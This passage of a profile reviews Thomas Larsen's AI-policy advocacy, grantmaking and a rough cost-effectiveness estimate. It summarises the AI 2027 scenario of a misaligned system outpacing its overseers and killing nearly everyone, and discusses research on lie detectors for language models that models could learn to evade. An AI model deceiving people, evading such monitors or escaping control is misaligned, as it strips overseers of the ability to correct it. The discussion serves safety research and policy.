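The Center for AI Policy invited congressional offices to use its model legislation in whole or in part. It soon made a narrower proposal as well. In July 2024, with an election approaching, *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) concentrated on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers. The Center announced a revised bill in April 2025, emphasising testing requirements for advanced systems.

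The Center closed in 2025 for lack of money. It had started with support from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and was already short of funds when it launched. That year, Green-Lowe appealed for donations and warned that the Center would have to shut within 30 days without them. Insiders blamed both funders' caution about advocacy and the Center's own mistakes, especially hiring too quickly. Staff had counted more than 400 meetings with congressional offices, and said that offices had accepted their edits to draft bills in three cases, but Congress never passed the Center's model legislation.

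Some of the Center's ideas have reappeared in a House proposal from July 2026. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the proposal would make the largest developers hire government-licensed verifiers to assess their safety measures continuously. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to a cabinet secretary, who could consider an emergency order. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since emergency powers are a fairly obvious idea, but it does suggest that the Center's requests were less eccentric than they looked in 2023.

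### The AI Futures Project and a treaty

Larsen moved to the AI Futures Project as a researcher. MATS lists him as a co-author of the project's best-known work, *AI 2027*, a scenario of the next few years published in April 2025. His co-authors included Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had given feedback on the buying-time post.

In the scenario, a fictional American company trains AI agents to write code and then to do AI research. The agents speed up the development of their successors, and within months the systems are better researchers than any human and their overseers can barely follow their work. China steals one of the models, so the company believes it has no time to lose. Its researchers then find evidence that the newest system is misaligned, and a small committee has to decide whether to continue. In one ending it continues, and AI eventually kills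 nearly everyone. In the other, the company shuts the system down, returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and succeeds in aligning the systems it builds next.

This is close to the best case in the 2022 post, where a warning arrives just before superintelligence and the company uses the time well. The rival also appears here, and even in the good ending the Americans can slow down only because they have some lead to give up.

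On Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, Larsen says he favours near-term transparency rules for companies that develop frontier AI. These would help governments understand what is happening and make it harder for a lab to secretly pursue an intelligence explosion, the kind of runaway improvement that *AI 2027* portrays. Once society is more alarmed, he thinks countries should agree to an international treaty not to build superintelligence, and he is keen on research into how to verify compliance.

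His immediate request is milder than the licensing system he proposed in 2023, and has had more success. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, citing laws in California and New York. The outlook for a treaty is worse. The same paper says that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, and that international meetings have turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

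Of Larsen's proposals, however, only a treaty would fully address the objection he took most seriously in 2022, because it could restrain careless developers abroad as well as at home. That depends on the verification methods he hopes to see, since a treaty that countries could secretly break would slow down only those that kept to it.

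## How Larsen judged grants himself

By spring 2023, a few months before he launched the Center for AI Policy, Larsen was a guest fund manager at the LTFF. He was assessing people in roughly the position he had been in a year earlier, just out of a training programme and looking for money to continue. Bergal and colleagues included two of his assessments in their payout report, and in both he approved a grant for interpretability research.

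### The Discovering Latent Knowledge team

The larger grant, $167,480, went to Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklmanos to continue a SERI MATS project on checking advanced AI systems for dishonesty. They were extending *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a paper by Burns and colleagues. Its method searches a language model's internal activity for a direction that tracks whether a statement is true, using the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one. If a model asserted something that its internal activity marked as false, researchers would be able to see the mismatch.

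Larsen had two tests for a grant like this: whether success would help with alignment, and how likely the team was to succeed.

Larsen was lukewarm on the first grant. He considered eliciting latent knowledge an important part of alignment, but expected this approach to improve monitoring slightly at most. He thought that even if the work went well, the detector would work only in the average case and would fail once developers explicitly trained a model against it. He had raised much the same worry about ARC's reporter in 2022, that a model would learn to think in ways the reporter would misread.

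A company that caught its system deceiving people could therefore carry on anyway, or train against the detector and lose its warning. Larsen still thought the research was worth something, because evidence of deception could help persuade people to stop before they built AGI. This is close to his argument for buying time, so he valued a technical grant partly for its effect on companies' decisions.

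On the second test, the team had produced reasonable work at SERI MATS, including the start of a replication of the paper. Their application was vague, so Larsen looked at the ideas in their LessWrong post. He liked their plans to connect the method to research on how networks compute and to test two statements at once, which gives more constraints than testing one. For example, "p and q" cannot be more probable than p, and a constraint like this can rule out directions that pass the method's original test but have nothing to do with truth.

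He wrote that these ideas "don't seem amazing", and noted that none of the four had an established research record. Strong references from Burns and from John Wentworth, Larsen's former mentor, made him a lot more excited. He seems to have approved the grant more because of the people than the plan, which was not unusual at the LTFF. In the same report, Oliver Habryka recommended $220,000 for Alexander Turner despite strongly disagreeing with the direction of Turner's research, because Turner kept producing better work than Habryka expected.

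The team became Cadenza Labs and described its work under the grant, from April to September 2023, in an appeal for more money on Manifund. With researchers at EleutherAI, it had rebuilt the method as an open-source library. It had also run experiments on why the method became less accurate when the prompt's wording changed. Apart from two early blog posts, however, it had mostly produced drafts, and it was still investigating whether the method measured what it was supposed to. The grant paid for a useful tool but produced little evidence about Larsen's main doubt, though six months is a short time for research.

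### Joseph Bloom and the case for getting a job

Larsen's other grant was $50,000 for Joseph Bloom to study decision transformers, models that learn to choose actions by predicting them from records of past behaviour. Bloom had already studied one trained on a simple task and found circuits, which are groups of components that together do an identifiable job. Larsen saw this as a useful early step towards "retargeting the search", which means finding the part of a model that plans and pointing it at a goal people have chosen. He also thought few people were doing interpretability on systems trained to act. A reference placed Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA, a training programme for alignment engineers.

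Larsen then asked what Bloom would do without the grant. Bloom would probably look for other funding and, if that failed, for a job as a research engineer at an organisation such as Redwood Research, Conjecture or Ought. Larsen encouraged him to apply for those jobs, because he thought people were generally more productive at an organisation than on their own. But the jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably get none of them, and then Larsen was happy to pay him to work independently.

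This is a sensible argument for a fallback, but a grant that arrives before the job search is over also makes the search less urgent.

Bloom did apply to DeepMind, which turned him down. He reported that one well-respected alignment researcher thought he might be learning more alone than he would at an organisation, and that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at DeepMind, disagreed. In June 2023, the LTFF paid $50,000 for Jay Bailey to work on Bloom's project with him.

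Donors on Manifund gave Bloom another $51,400. After several failed attempts to find circuits, he and Bailey identified and altered a decision transformer's internal representation of its small grid world. Bloom wrote that he could not claim this had advanced alignment or interpretability much. He switched to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can often interpret, and worked on them under Nanda at MATS.

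Bloom's switch worked. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* credits him with SAE Lens, a widely used software library for this research, and with partnering with DeepMind on Gemma Scope. He is now Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*. Manifund counts its support for him among its best early grants, but the LTFF had backed him first, so Larsen deserves some of the credit. Larsen was right about Bloom and probably too hopeful about decision transformers. Bloom's career also partly supports Larsen's view of independent research, since Bloom did his most influential work after finding a supervisor and collaborators.

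Zhang and colleagues list Larsen as an author of their report for May 2023 to March 2024, but he signed none of its write-ups. Zhang wrote all of its highlighted assessments, and the managers who had investigated those grants reviewed what he wrote. Two grants are too few to judge Larsen's record as an evaluator.

### The microdoom estimate

Neither of Larsen's write-ups includes a numerical estimate of how much good the grant might do. He argued for such estimates in *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about why nobody ranked projects meant to improve the long-term future the way GiveWell ranks global health charities. One commenter thought evaluators could do no better than judge people's track records and reasoning. Larsen thought they could do better. He mentioned that he was a guest fund manager at the LTFF and said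 he would love to fund a well-run attempt.

Larsen gave two examples, which he called silly. The comment is also on his forum profile. The unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe.

His first example was a project to pass a law regulating the training of frontier AI. He gave it a 4% chance of success, starting from how often bills pass, and guessed that the law would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point:

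0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms

He compared this with a year of research by an average SERI MATS scholar. About 100 people had worked on alignment for ten years, which makes 1,000 person-years, and he raised this arbitrarily to 3,000 because it seemed low. He supposed that they had solved 1% of the problem, and that solving all of it would be half of what humanity needs to avoid catastrophe. If the scholar is as good as the average researcher so far, a year's work is worth:

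0.5 × 0.01 × 1/3,000 = 0.0000017, or about 1.7 microdooms

Larsen rounded this down to 1.6. On these figures, the attempt to pass a law is worth about 240 years of research. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Law, in microdooms | Year of research, in microdooms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1.7 | 240 |
| The law has a 1% chance of passing | 100 | 1.7 | 60 |
| The law cuts risk by 0.1 points | 40 | 1.7 | 24 |
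| The law raises risk by 5 points | −2,000 | 1.7 | The law does harm |
| Researchers have solved 10% of alignment | 400 | 17 | 24 |
| The field has done 1,000 person-years | 400 | 5 | 80 |

The law still comes out ahead even if one of these guesses is ten times too generous to it. But the chance that the law does harm could easily reverse the result. Larsen himself estimated that a law would add 5 points of risk if it created a licensing body that the industry then captured. If a good law cuts risk by 1 point, the expected benefit disappears once the chance of capture reaches one in six.

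Larsen noted that the project might make later attempts at regulation harder. He expected it to fail 96% of the time, so if each failure raised risk by an average of only 0.04 points, that would cancel the whole gain. After launching the Center for AI Policy, he acknowledged that it might do damage through political blunders, polarisation or conflict with other groups, and that some senior people he had consulted were pessimistic for such reasons. Congress never passed the Center's bill, but that is weak evidence about an estimate that gave such a project a 4% chance.

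The comparison also sets a whole campaign against one person's year, so it is fairer to compare costs. The Cadenza grant paid four people for six months, or two person-years. If the four were average scholars, their work would be worth about 3.3 microdooms, at roughly $50,000 per microdoom. At that price, 400 microdooms of research would cost $20 million, so the campaign would be the better buy if it cost less.

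Larsen acknowledged other faults in his calculation. It leaves out what is probably most of the value of a scholar's year, which is learning to do better research later or attracting other people to the field. He also said he would normally use ranges, because multiplying single guesses introduces errors. One likely source of error is that his two figures for the law are connected, since a stricter law would probably reduce risk more but be less likely to pass.

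The commenter agreed that such calculations can clarify an evaluator's own thinking, but doubted Larsen's claim that ten hours of work on each could narrow the uncertainty. The commenter noted, for instance, that calling alignment "50% of what is necessary" could mean that a solution halves the risk or that it is half of the total work, and that these give different results. The commenter also worried that a final figure would mislead donors who knew less about the field, and wanted charities to publish their own estimates and assumptions.

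Someone working on biosecurity replied that projects do get feedback on their earlier steps, such as how well a method detects known viruses. That feedback helps to compare similar projects, but is much less useful for comparing a law with a research programme, because someone still has to guess how each step affects the risk of catastrophe.

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines a broader objection, that effects on the far future may be so hard to predict that near-term effects should mostly decide what people do. Larsen's comparison avoids part of this problem because both projects aim to prevent the same catastrophe, so he could rank them without valuing the far future. But he still had to predict what a law would do, and on that point the sceptics have the stronger argument. The estimate is useful for finding the assumptions that matter most, but the figure of 400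 should not decide a grant. An LTFF evaluator who commented on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* described a more modest use, making rough estimates for whole classes of grants to guide his general thinking.

### $100,000 through Manifund

In 2025 Larsen became one of Manifund's regrantors, AI safety specialists who each receive a budget to give away. Manifund let regrantors make grants without a committee to encourage speculative choices, and it wanted them to find small projects that larger funders had missed (Manifund, 2025).

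Larsen's choices were speculative. On his profile, he said he wanted to fund think tanks interested in working on AI safety and people starting out in AI governance. Yet $80,000 of his $100,000 went to two highly theoretical projects.

One was research on acausal interactions by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen. Suppose two copies of a program must each decide whether to cooperate with the other. Neither can influence the other, but both will make the same choice because they reason identically. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, each copy refuses to cooperate, and both do worse than if they had cooperated. According to Manifund's *Acausal safety*, the team feared that ordinary training would push AI systems towards this theory and that the systems would pass it on to their successors.

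Larsen gave the project $30,000 at first. He thought the team had some of the clearest thinking in the world on the subject, and everyone he trusted and asked about them was positive. He mainly worried that the subject was so difficult that they might make no progress, and that any progress might be harmful. He added that Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder and now called Coefficient Giving, did not pay for such work. He soon corrected this, saying that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of its grants, would not pay, but Open Philanthropy could still recommend the work to other donors. He thought his argument still held because the pool of money was much smaller without Good Ventures.

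He later added his last $10,000 because fewer people had donated than he expected. In total he gave half of the $80,050 that Nguyen withdrew for the project. By then the team was focusing on how well language models reason about questions, such as those in philosophy, that have no answer to check against, and had built a dataset to measure this.

The other $40,000 went to Thane Ruthenis for "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models". Ruthenis wants a solution for the case where alignment is extremely hard and people get only one try. He proposes building a model of the world that people can fully understand and that has no goals of its own. In *Research Agenda*, he set himself a rough deadline of 2030.

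Larsen thought the project would probably not matter, because it was very hard and unlikely to work. He funded it because success would be important, the cost was low and most grantmakers would find the work difficult to assess. He also thought it would be silly if a lack of money kept Ruthenis from moving to the United States to work with others in person. He evidently still favored working with other people, as he had at the time of Bloom's application, even when funding an independent researcher.

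AI Digest, which explains AI progress to the public, received $10,000. Larsen particularly liked its Agent Village, where AI agents attempt tasks less narrow than those in a benchmark, and its explanation of METR's graph. He had no major reservations and said there was a good chance he would give more, though his remaining money went to the acausal project.

Another $10,000 went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Larsen thought it had had a huge impact and could not get money from many of the usual sources. He declared a conflict of interest because Lightcone had worked under contract with his employer, the AI Futures Project, on *AI 2027*, and was still doing follow-up work. He said the donation was for general support, not payment for those services. The disclosure lets other donors discount his praise, which is worth doing because his own project relied on Lightcone's work.
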